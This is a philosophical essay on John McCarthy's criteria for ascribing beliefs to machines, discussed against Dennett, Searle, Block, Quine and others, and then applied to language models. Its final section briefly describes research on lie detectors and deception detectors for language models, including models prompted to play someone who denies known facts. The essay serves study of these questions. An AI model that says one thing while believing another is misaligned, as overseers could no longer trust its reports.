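When several predicates meet his criteria, McCarthy says that a system believes p in state s if every reasonably good B makes B(s, p) true. The system's beliefs are therefore the ones that all the good predicates ascribe to it. In a cold room, both predicates above ascribe the belief that the room is too cold, so by this rule the thermostat believes that. Only one ascribes a belief about a number of degrees, so the thermostat has no belief about that.

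The rule becomes less helpful as the good predicates differ more. Two of them might each explain the same action well, but by different pairs of belief and goal. The part they share would then contain neither pair, so it would not explain the action.

McCarthy didn't expect this to happen often, and drew an analogy with codebreaking. Someone who solves a cryptogram guesses what kind of cipher it is and what parts of the text mean, and stops when the guesses turn the whole text into a plausible message. She never proves that her solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up, except for very short cryptograms. In the analogy, β corresponds to the general idea of a cipher and B to the particular cipher used.

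Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in the 1940s why codebreakers can be so confident in a solution. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. But only a tiny fraction of letter sequences make sense in English, so after roughly 30 letters, more than one key is unlikely to produce a readable message. This depends on the key being short compared with the message. If the key is as long as the message, a suitable key can turn any text into any message of that length.

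A belief predicate could be like such a key, an enormous table in which an observer pairs each state of a machine with any sentence he likes. McCarthy's preference for economy doesn't quite exclude such a table, because it concerns the number of beliefs and how much they change, not the length of the rule that assigns them. For the analogy to hold, the rule must also be short. His preference for predicates that cover a whole family of machines helps exclude such tables, because a table made for one machine is unlikely to work for another.

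The thermostat is like a very short cryptogram with two solutions, because a second set of beliefs also fits its behavior. We get this set by exchanging "too cold" and "too hot" throughout and adding the belief that the furnace cools rooms. In a cold room, the thermostat then believes that the room is too hot and turns on the furnace to cool it. When the room has warmed up, it believes that the room is OK, as it would expect. These beliefs are consistent, change in an orderly way and lead to action that serves the thermostat's goal.

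The most natural objection to the exchanged version is that cold air produces the state, so the belief should be about cold. McCarthy's second condition supports this objection if "observation" means a belief that is usually right about its cause, but he didn't say that it does. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar requirement explicit in *Radical interpretation* (1974). He asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles was that we should take Karl to believe what we would believe in his place. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. McCarthy's preference for families of machines guards against the same mistake.

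Some philosophers think even a very long text has several solutions. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only what its speakers do and say. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. Further questions don't help, since the linguist can adjust his translation of other words, such as "same", to preserve either choice.

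Quine held that any two languages have several equally legitimate systems of translation. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, points out that two such systems may translate the same sentence into sentences that differ in truth value, which raises a problem for our ordinary notion of belief. Suppose a speaker sincerely agrees to such a sentence. One translator will ascribe a true belief to him and another a false one, and if Quine is right, both ascriptions are legitimate.

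Davidson reached a similar conclusion about interpreting people. What a person says depends both on what he believes and on what his words mean, so an interpreter has to work out the two together. If she changes her reading of his words, she can often compensate by changing which beliefs she ascribes to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarizes such arguments as the claim that there can never be a unique, correct way of determining what someone means and believes. Davidson didn't find this alarming, and compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but record the same facts.

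McCarthy replied to worries of this kind that radically different but equally good ascriptions probably don't exist for systems of practical interest. If they did, he argued, "we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in our ascriptions of belief to our acquaintances." This doesn't answer Quine, because his rival translations agree about everything a speaker does, so we wouldn't notice them in daily life. We also take the words of people who share our language at face value. But McCarthy could reasonably say that he doesn't need an answer, since a technician who wants to know why a job won't run loses nothing if two ascriptions lead her to exactly the same predictions and repairs.

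### How many consequences are obvious?

Under the first criterion, even an observer who has settled on one predicate has to decide which consequences of a machine's beliefs the machine also believes. If he includes too few, he can't predict that it will put simple facts together. If he includes all of them, he credits it with more reasoning than any machine could do.

Logicians call the second mistake logical omniscience. It comes from a standard definition of belief that Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962. On this definition, an agent's beliefs leave open a range of possible worlds, and the agent believes p if p is true in all of them. If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every world where p is true, so an agent who believes p also believes q, no matter how long the proof is. The agent also believes every truth of logic, since those hold in all worlds.

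In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Kurt Konolige, a researcher at SRI International, illustrated the mistake of assuming that anyone who believes the rules of a game also believes everything that follows from them. In his example, two computer agents are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first concludes that the second must then know whether White can force a win from the opening position. After reflection the second agrees, and they decide that there is no reason to play. The rules do determine the answer, because chess is a finite game, but no foreseeable computer could search all the possible games to find it.

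Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) addressed the problem by distinguishing two kinds of belief. An agent's explicit beliefs are those it actually holds, whether or not it stores them as sentences, and its implicit beliefs include everything that follows from them. Levesque still modeled implicit belief with possible worlds, so the chess players have an implicit belief about whether White can force a win. For explicit belief, he replaced complete worlds with situations, in which a sentence may have no truth value or be both true and false.

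This removes omniscience, but also some easy conclusions. Suppose an agent explicitly believes "The desk is at home" and "If the desk is at home, it is in the county". In ordinary logic, the second sentence is true if the desk is not at home or if it is in the county. A situation that makes "The desk is at home" both true and false therefore makes both beliefs true, even if it does not make "The desk is in the county" true. So the agent need not explicitly believe that the desk is in the county. McCarthy's first criterion would require that belief, because it follows so obviously from the other two. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, extends Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. It also presents a second logic in which, roughly, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

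Konolige took a different approach and modelled the reasoning itself. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, a thesis that he developed into a book in 1986, represents an agent by a set of initial beliefs in some internal language and a process for deducing further ones. If Δ is the initial set and ρ is the agent's set of inference rules, then the agent believes p if the rules in ρ can derive p from Δ:

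`Bel = {p : Δ ⊢ρ p}`

The rules may be too weak to derive everything that follows logically. An agent whose rules only let it look a few moves ahead can know how chess works and have no belief about whether White can force a win. Another agent, with a rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q", will believe that the desk is in the county. What counts as obvious thus depends on the agent, which seems right, since a consequence that is obvious to a theorem-proving program may not be obvious to a trip planner.

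To use Konolige's model, an observer must know or guess the agent's rules, which McCarthy's criteria do not require. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) loosened this requirement a little by letting the agent's reasoning be any finite computation that meets certain constraints. They proved that one agent can then reason soundly about another's beliefs by using its own mechanism to simulate the other's. The thermostat has no sentences and draws no inferences, so there is nothing to simulate. Konolige's model fits the programs that McCarthy most wanted to build, whose initial beliefs would be sentences in memory.

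### When the designer already knows the answer

Programs that reason from stored sentences are also the hardest test of the criteria, because an observer can compare the beliefs he ascribes to them with the sentences themselves, whereas he can compare the beliefs he ascribes to a thermostat only with his intuitions. For this reason, McCarthy admitted that it would be embarrassing if his definition approved a set of beliefs entirely different from the stored sentences.

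Small differences between the beliefs ascribed to a program and the sentences it stores are not a problem. By the first criterion, the program also believes obvious consequences of those sentences that it hasn't stored. By the seventh, an observer need not ascribe belief in a stored sentence that no part of the program uses, since doing so would explain nothing the program does.

The faulty scheduler that reports "Jones has used up his quota" and keeps running his jobs is a harder case. The fifth criterion supports ascribing the belief because the system asserts it. The fourth counts against it, since a system that believed it and wanted to enforce quotas would refuse the jobs. An observer could satisfy both criteria by ascribing a goal of deceiving the operator, but nothing else in the program is evidence of such a goal. It is simpler to say that the system believes Jones has time left and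 that its reports are faulty, which also leads the programmer to the bug.

If nearly all of a program's stored sentences were like that, its designer could no longer find the fault by looking for one false belief, because she wouldn't know whether the criteria had picked out the wrong beliefs or the program had never used its sentences as she intended.

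## Whether ascribed beliefs are real

McCarthy's criteria help an observer choose between two accounts of what a machine believes. Someone could accept the better account as a convenient way of talking and still doubt that the machine believes anything. McCarthy spent little time on this doubt, but philosophers who wrote about the same kinds of machine discussed it at length. They disagreed about whether successful prediction, the machine's inner workings or something else would settle it.

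### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three methods, which he calls stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, a player works out the move from the laws of nature and the machine's physical state. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to attempt it. From the design stance, she ignores the materials and assumes that each part will do its job, so if she knows the program she can follow its instructions herself. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to do this. From the intentional stance, she assumes that the machine is rational and ascribes to it information, such as where the pieces are, and goals, such as checkmate. She then works out the most reasonable move and expects the machine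 to make it.

Predictions from the intentional stance are the riskiest. Like predictions from the design stance, they fail if the machine breaks down, but they also fail if the program has a weakness or if the player predicting its move can't find the best one. Still, the intentional stance often works when no other method is practical. Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour this way.

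In 1971 he argued that we can call a chess computer's information "beliefs" or "belief-analogues" and will calculate the same moves from it either way. He did not claim that such a system really has beliefs. He considered the choice of stance practical. The computer's opponent needs the intentional stance, someone redesigning it needs the design stance, and a repairman needs the physical stance. The opponent can also refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer and "accept its checkmates".

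### Beliefs as real patterns

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He excludes objects such as a lectern, because ascribing beliefs to them gives us no new power to predict. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. But we already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

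That answer makes belief look like a product of our ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone, without ascribing beliefs to us. If they could, we might be believers only to less clever observers. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords, but countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they miss a real pattern. Dennett thinks that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

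A decade later, Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offered a way to measure such patterns. He shows six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by a program that draws black bars on white and then adds noise. Someone can send a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule "ten black, then ten white" with a list of exceptions. If some such description takes fewer than 900 bits, the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing.

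Two people can find different patterns in the same dots, and both patterns can be real. One person might use a simple rule that is often wrong, while the other uses a complicated rule that is wrong less often. If they bet on the next dot and allow for their errors, both can get rich. Dennett thinks describing people by their beliefs is like using the simple rule. His most elaborate example is set in Life, the grid that McCarthy also filled with robots. Suppose an enormous arrangement of cells runs a chess program. An observer could predict what it will do by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations, or by working out White's best move in her head. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage it, but it saves almost all of the work.

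Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use although nobody could find one by taking an object apart. *Real Patterns* calls this position mild realism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist the position is, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. In the Game of Life example, the test would count the complexity of the rule for reading cells as chess moves as well as the complexity of the chess. McCarthy's codebreaking analogy also needed to take the complexity of the interpretation into account.

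### Where McCarthy disagreed

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy wrote that Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines were very similar to his own. He thought they differed mainly in that Dennett defended the general claim that we may ascribe such qualities, while McCarthy wanted criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines.

Dennett and McCarthy also differ in what the observer assumes at the start. Dennett's observer first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, ascribes the beliefs it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and lowers her estimate of its rationality when it falls short. McCarthy's observer starts by ascribing no beliefs and adds one only when it helps explain something.

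Dennett says that a player's prediction of a chess computer's moves may depend on whether she thinks it has information about her, such as her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. McCarthy thought Dennett credited these programs with too much. Their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and they believed almost no general propositions about chess, which in his opinion explained many of their weaknesses. He gave the example that no program of the time could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn, one that lags behind its neighbours, and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. A program with this belief would need rules for deriving it from the position and would have to use it in choosing which moves to examine. An opponent who assumed that the program was rational might expect it to keep attacking the pawn for the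 next ten moves. By McCarthy's account, she should expect it to attack the pawn only when its search happened to find some advantage in doing so.

They disagreed about logic for a similar reason. Dennett describes a mouse that sees a cat on the left and cheese on the right. We predict that it will go right because we ascribe to it the beliefs that there is a cat to the left and that if there is a cat to the left, it had better not go left. The mouse must therefore follow modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Dennett says that, to predict what it will do, we may ascribe to it either many rules of inference and few beliefs about logic, or few rules and many such beliefs. We must ascribe at least one rule, because an animal with none would never draw a conclusion from its beliefs.

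McCarthy distinguished between using a law of logic and believing it. Many programs of the 1970s could use modus ponens. To believe it, a program would need a language with sentences about sentences, and some principle connecting what it can prove with what is true. It could then reason about its own ability to use new facts. For example, a program might know only that flight 12 leaves from gate 4 if the flight is on time. If it believed modus ponens, it could see that learning whether the flight is on time might tell it where to go, and ask. A program that merely uses modus ponens would draw the conclusion if given the missing fact, but couldn't work out in advance that it needed the fact. The two programs behave differently only when they have to look for information, so Dennett's free choice between describing rules and ascribing beliefs does no harm for the mouse, but it would matter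 for the robots McCarthy wanted to build.

Dennett and McCarthy disagree less about malfunctions than they may seem to. Dennett held that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance, whereas McCarthy used words such as "believes" and "tried" to diagnose a heating system with a stuck valve. Predicting that a valve will stick takes physics, but once it has stuck, knowing that the controller tried to turn off the water helps us diagnose the fault.

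McCarthy also thought that prediction was too modest an aim. Someone could predict the paths of the planets to any accuracy without knowing that energy is conserved. Similarly, we want to be able to say that nothing we tell a person will convince him that 2 + 2 = 5, which is a statement about every possible conversation. Dennett could accept this, since he says that his patterns support generalizations as well as predictions. It is harder to accommodate McCarthy's other complaint, that Dennett made too little use of his own design stance and did not discuss how someone might build a system in which beliefs cause behaviour. McCarthy took up that stance himself in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990).

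### A belief that the program does not store

Dennett had a reason for ascribing beliefs to a program without looking for them inside it. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls how the designer of one chess program criticized another: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early." The tendency came from the way its other parts worked together. A program might behave like this if, for instance, it scored positions by the number of squares its pieces attacked and looked only a few moves ahead, since the queen attacks more squares than any other piece.

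Dennett was arguing against Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentences in an inner language of thought. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the example is compatible with his theory. He argued that the program's representations of the board have to be explicit because its processes operate on them, but a rule that only describes how the program gets from one representation to the next does not have to be. Dennett later compared such rules to the principles of aerodynamics, which birds' wings conform to without representing them.

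McCarthy's criteria also allow us to say that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" when it doesn't store that belief. They even support ascribing it, since one unchanging belief explains many moves. But the belief would be a general proposition about chess, and McCarthy said that such programs had almost no beliefs of that kind. His distinction between using and believing suggests why he might have resisted this one. If the program stored its policy as a sentence and could reason with it, it could give up the policy when someone explained that an early queen loses time. As things are, it will keep bringing the queen out early until a programmer changes how it awards points. The ascription is therefore useful to an opponent, but it would mislead someone who hoped to improve the program by telling it things, as McCarthy had wanted people to do with the advice taker.

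Allen Newell, who helped create the Logic Theory Machine, took a third position in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). He added a level to those at which engineers describe a computer, immediately above the level of the symbols that programs manipulate. This new level describes an agent only by its goals, its possible actions and its knowledge. Its one law is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Knowledge is whatever an observer has to ascribe to the agent to compute its behaviour from this law. It has no particular form, so two programs might hold the same knowledge, one in sentences and the other in tables.

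Newell recognized that this was close to the intentional stance, but he regarded levels as real features of computer systems, not as points of view to adopt. He also called the knowledge level radically incomplete, because the principle often fails to determine what the agent will do and the underlying symbols may prevent it from using what it knows.

Newell's view differs from Dennett's in how it explains the early queen moves. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so if an agent's knowledge includes everything that follows from those rules, the principle of rationality predicts perfect play. Newell could then explain the queen moves one level down, as the program's failure to use what it knows, whereas the designer in Dennett's story explained them by a mistaken belief. McCarthy's first criterion falls between these views because it ascribes only the obvious consequences of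 what a machine believes, and the best opening move is not an obvious consequence of the rules of chess.

### Searle's objection

John Searle thought that ascribing beliefs to machines in this way overlooked what a mind is. He once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed essentially the same three as in his 1979 paper. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* quotes Searle's account, in which he gives McCarthy's answer as his favourite example of an exaggerated claim about computers.

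Searle's objection comes mainly from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). It can be laid out in five steps, with the vocabulary of the last two taken partly from his reply to commentators and from later work:

1. The study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. A theory that denies this is false.
2. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as we do, then so do most of the other machines in the room. The word "belief" no longer marks something that minds have and thermostats lack, so a theory that uses it this way can't tell us what is special about minds.
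3. The difference between what is mental and what isn't must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.
4. When we say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, we are describing it as if it had a belief. We do this because tools serve our purposes.
5. Only some systems have intrinsic intentionality, which means that their states are about something whether or not anyone describes them that way. Brains have it because of their causal powers, and no system gets it just by running a program.

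To support the fifth step, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room following written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The answers are convincing, but the man doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand them either.

McCarthy's commentary, published with the article, answers the second step directly, since he did not ascribe beliefs to telephones or light switches. His criteria also go some way towards answering the third. Under them, calling a hurricane a mind is justified only if its supposed beliefs explain what it does. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat, but this did not erase the difference between it and a person. Searle pointed out that real beliefs can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious. Because McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, he could agree that a thermostat's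 beliefs can't have these qualities.

The first step assumes what McCarthy disputed, and Searle said he was asserting it without argument. But the thermostat may not meet McCarthy's own standard, which is that an ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. If "she believes the room is cold" tells us partly that her state is about the room however others interpret it, the same may not be true of the thermostat. Its behaviour also fits a second set of beliefs, with "too hot" and "too cold" exchanged, and it is the observer who rejects that set.

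Dennett has a partial answer to this. He agrees that a simple thermostat has only the thinnest connection with heat, because someone could attach the same mechanism to a water tank or a train to control its level or speed. He then imagines adding an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another setting in which the same inner organization would work, until in practice we can interpret its states only as being about heat and this room. On this view, a state can be about something to a greater or lesser degree. Searle could still say that the improved thermostat only makes our "as if" description harder to replace.

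McCarthy also replied to the Chinese room argument. Searle had considered a version in which the man memorizes all the rules and does the work in his head. McCarthy called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the process might if it meets the other conditions for understanding. This exposes a gap in Searle's argument, since what is true of whoever carries out a process may not be true of the process, but it doesn't show that the process understands Chinese. McCarthy had no account of what makes a state be about something, and Searle did not explain which causal powers a brain has that a computer lacks. A technician can ignore the dispute, because both men would expect the thermostat to turn off the furnace when someone holds a candle under it.

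### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves well but whose inner structure is plainly wrong. Block considers a typed conversation of fixed length, say an hour. The number of such conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a person types the first remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three remarks, and so on. It will converse sensibly on any subject for an hour. Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that any intelligence in the replies belonged to the programmers.

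The list would be too large for anyone to build, but Block replied that a definition of intelligence must correctly classify possible machines as well as actual ones. McCarthy and Claude Shannon had already raised the problem in their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), where they described a machine that looks up its response to every possible input in a kind of dictionary. They concluded that an adequate definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its answers.

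Within the limits of a typed conversation, Block's machine passes the test Dennett gives in *True Believers*. We can predict the gist of its replies by treating it as a sensible person, and we have no other practical way to predict them. It also passes the test in *Real Patterns*, since saying that it answers as a sensible person would takes far fewer words than copying out the list. Dennett says that his definition "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer", but the constraint comes from the fact that nothing of a practical size could behave so well without a rich inner organization, rather than from the definition itself. Block's machine is exempt because its size doesn't matter to Block's argument.

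McCarthy's criteria, read literally, also allow beliefs to be ascribed to this machine, even though they refer to internal states. The machine's state records the conversation so far, and an observer can pair each state with the beliefs that a sensible person would have at that point. These beliefs change when someone tells the machine something, include their own obvious consequences, and agree with what the machine asserts. Economy doesn't exclude them, because the observer needs them to account for the replies.

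Ascribing beliefs to Block's machine does not help anyone repair it, although one of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs was that they make faults easier to find. Suppose the machine outputs that Boston is in Maine. In a program that stores this belief in one place, the programmer can find it, see what caused it and correct it. In Block's machine, she would have to rewrite every conversation in which Boston's location makes a difference. McCarthy could exclude the machine by adding a criterion that a single state or item must help to produce many different answers. This would include the 1956 remark in the definition of belief, where the seven criteria omit it.

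### McCarthy's answers to Ryle and Davidson

A criterion of this kind makes sense only if belief can be defined by a machine's states. Gilbert Ryle had argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that looking for such definitions is a mistake. In his view, to say that someone believes the ice is thin is to say that he tends to skate warily and warn other people, not that something is going on behind his behaviour. Ryle compared the mistake to that of a visitor who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

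Ryle says that mental qualities can't and shouldn't be defined by states, and McCarthy described *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* as partly an attempt to define them that way. He replied that Ryle had implicitly required any definition to be first-order, so that it picks out the beliefs directly, and to refer to the state of the world. McCarthy dropped both requirements, the second because mental terms may have a definite meaning only within an approximate, or simplified, theory of the system. This answers the claim that such definitions are impossible, but not the claim that nobody should attempt them. McCarthy defended the attempt only by appealing to the needs of a designer. He complained that Ryle's idea of epistemology was too narrow to help with a program that has to decide to call a travel agent to find out how to get to Boston.

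Davidson had argued that psychology does not reduce to the physical sciences in any important sense. McCarthy thought this was true in one sense but had little to do with minds. Relays, neurons and logic gates are all universal computing elements, so people can build the same things from any of them. We therefore can't determine from physics which information processes exist, and computer science is no more reducible to physics than psychology is.

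Davidson argued against physical definitions of belief partly because we ascribe beliefs to people by finding them largely consistent and rational, and physics has no such standard. McCarthy accepted this argument only for first-order definitions. His second-order definition keeps the standard by including consistency and rational action among the criteria for judging a belief predicate, while the predicate itself refers only to sentences and the states of a machine.

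## Beliefs ascribed to language models

McCarthy's belief predicate pairs a machine's states with sentences, so anyone applying it to a language model must first decide what counts as the machine. This is obvious for a thermostat, but for a language model there are at least three candidates: the network, a single conversation with it, and the character it presents, usually a helpful assistant.

### What the believer would be

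A model's weights contain whatever it learned in training, which is a reason to treat the network as the machine that has the beliefs. But the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so the network alone would have only one state, and its beliefs could never change, whatever people told it. It would also often contradict itself. The same weights might produce a geography lesson in one conversation and, at a novelist's request, a speech arguing that the earth is flat in another.

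Both problems disappear if the machine is the network together with the text of one conversation so far. Every new word then puts the machine in a new state, and the two conversations are two machines that may have different beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because different computers may produce successive replies. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which runs on many computers around the world but is a single cart to the customer.

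A character can change in the middle of a conversation, and the same character can appear in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, therefore add two candidates for a mind besides the conversation itself: a character within one conversation, and a character that a model presents across many. They regard these three as the strongest candidates, if there is a mind at all.

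Whether to ascribe beliefs to the network or to the conversation is partly a matter of measurement. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave two models cases such as the transcript of a game in which one player is secretly a werewolf. They had the model reason about each case in writing five separate times, and from each piece of reasoning they sampled several answers to a question such as how likely a given player was to be the werewolf. About half of the variation among the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same piece. So conversations with the same network tend to share beliefs, but an observer who ascribes all beliefs to the network will usually predict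 decisions less accurately than one who ascribes some to the conversation.

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models have to decide by convention what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what the helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition ascribes the belief to the assistant even while the model is playing another character. The researchers sample five answers to each question and keep only the questions where the assistant agrees with the known facts. Then they have the model play someone who denies those facts and test whether a probe can still recover the default belief.

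### Role play

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, doubts that there is a believer behind the characters a language model plays. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that words for mental states apply to the character and shouldn't be taken literally when applied to the system that plays it. A network trained on human text can continue the lines of almost any speaker. Further training makes the assistant by far the most likely speaker, but the assistant is still a character. Saying that the assistant believes Paris is in France is then rather like saying that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer.

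Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model can answer every question consistently without having settled on an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. An observer who said halfway through that the model believed the object was a pencil would have been wrong, and so would one who said it was a mouse.

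Shanahan also argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and we keep track of the truth, at least in some areas, because doing so helps us survive and reproduce. A network could likewise keep track of the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

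This reply leads to what I think is the most serious difficulty for the role-play account: the assistant is so often right. An actor who plays a doctor only has to sound like one. If a model playing a doctor gives correct diagnoses in cases that no text describes, accurate information about medicine must be guiding the performance, and the character can't be its source. Shanahan can describe this as information encoded in the weights and reserve "belief" for creatures that check what they say against the world. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats, so he would have had no reason to restrict the word in this way.

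### Interpretation and prediction

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, according to which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. This is close to Dennett's view of the intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasize in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent.

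Lederman and Mahowald also describe how a language model can invent a name for a thing and go on using it. Some people think of a model as a kind of library, whose words have meaning only because the people who first wrote them meant something. This view has trouble explaining how the invented name refers to the thing, because no earlier human use connects the two. An interpretationist can explain it by saying that the model intends the name to refer to the thing.

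In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look beyond behaviour and ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. On representations, they argue that models satisfy key conditions from several theories, including those on which a state represents whatever it carries information about and those on which its structure must mirror that of the thing it represents.

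A common complaint is that it is too easy to interpret a system as having beliefs. Chalmers speaks only of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned its users' remarks into questions, would then have had a quasi-desire to know more about them. McCarthy's preference for economy partly answers this objection, since a few rules for rearranging sentences explain everything ELIZA did without mentioning desires.

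A stronger objection is that a language model's beliefs may change too often to help predict its behavior. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a model's beliefs depend far more on context than a person's or an animal's, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play along. An interpreter who can ascribe new beliefs for every prompt will always find some that fit, but those beliefs won't help predict the response to the next prompt.

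### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder designed their main experiment to meet this objection. They took 500 cases from each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. They asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked how likely something was, in numbers or in words, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. If a model has a belief about a case, one number, its degree of belief z, should predict all 16 answers.

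One number can encode any behaviour at all if the rule for reading it is complicated enough. This is the problem of the codebreaker whose key is as long as the message, and Smolin and Wilder deal with it by allowing only very simple rules. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance that the model answers yes is

`logit P(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0`

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), which maps the numbers between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers. Each question j has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which are the same for every patient. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief makes a yes more likely.

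The researchers used some of a model's answers to infer a hidden number, z, for each case, then used z to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. With the strong models, rules learned in two areas also worked well in the third. Adding a second hidden number for each case brought no detectable improvement.

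Some of the decisions differed only in wording. A model might have to say yes if the probability was above a third, or accept a bet that wins two points or loses one, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who just wants the best average result would give the same answer to all three. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet. Such differences largely disappeared in the strongest model.

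For the best models, simply asking for a probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the full method. But a stated probability may leave something out. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, provide a test for this. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30 percent chance of disease but orders a test for only one, and in many such pairs the patient it tests is more often ill. Its decisions then contain information about the disease that its stated probabilities lack, so those probabilities can't be the beliefs it acts on. Formally, once we know the stated belief P, the action a should tell us nothing more about the true state θ:

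`a ⊥ θ | P(θ | x)`

Smolin and Wilder applied a similar check to the beliefs they inferred and found that capable models usually had little information left over.

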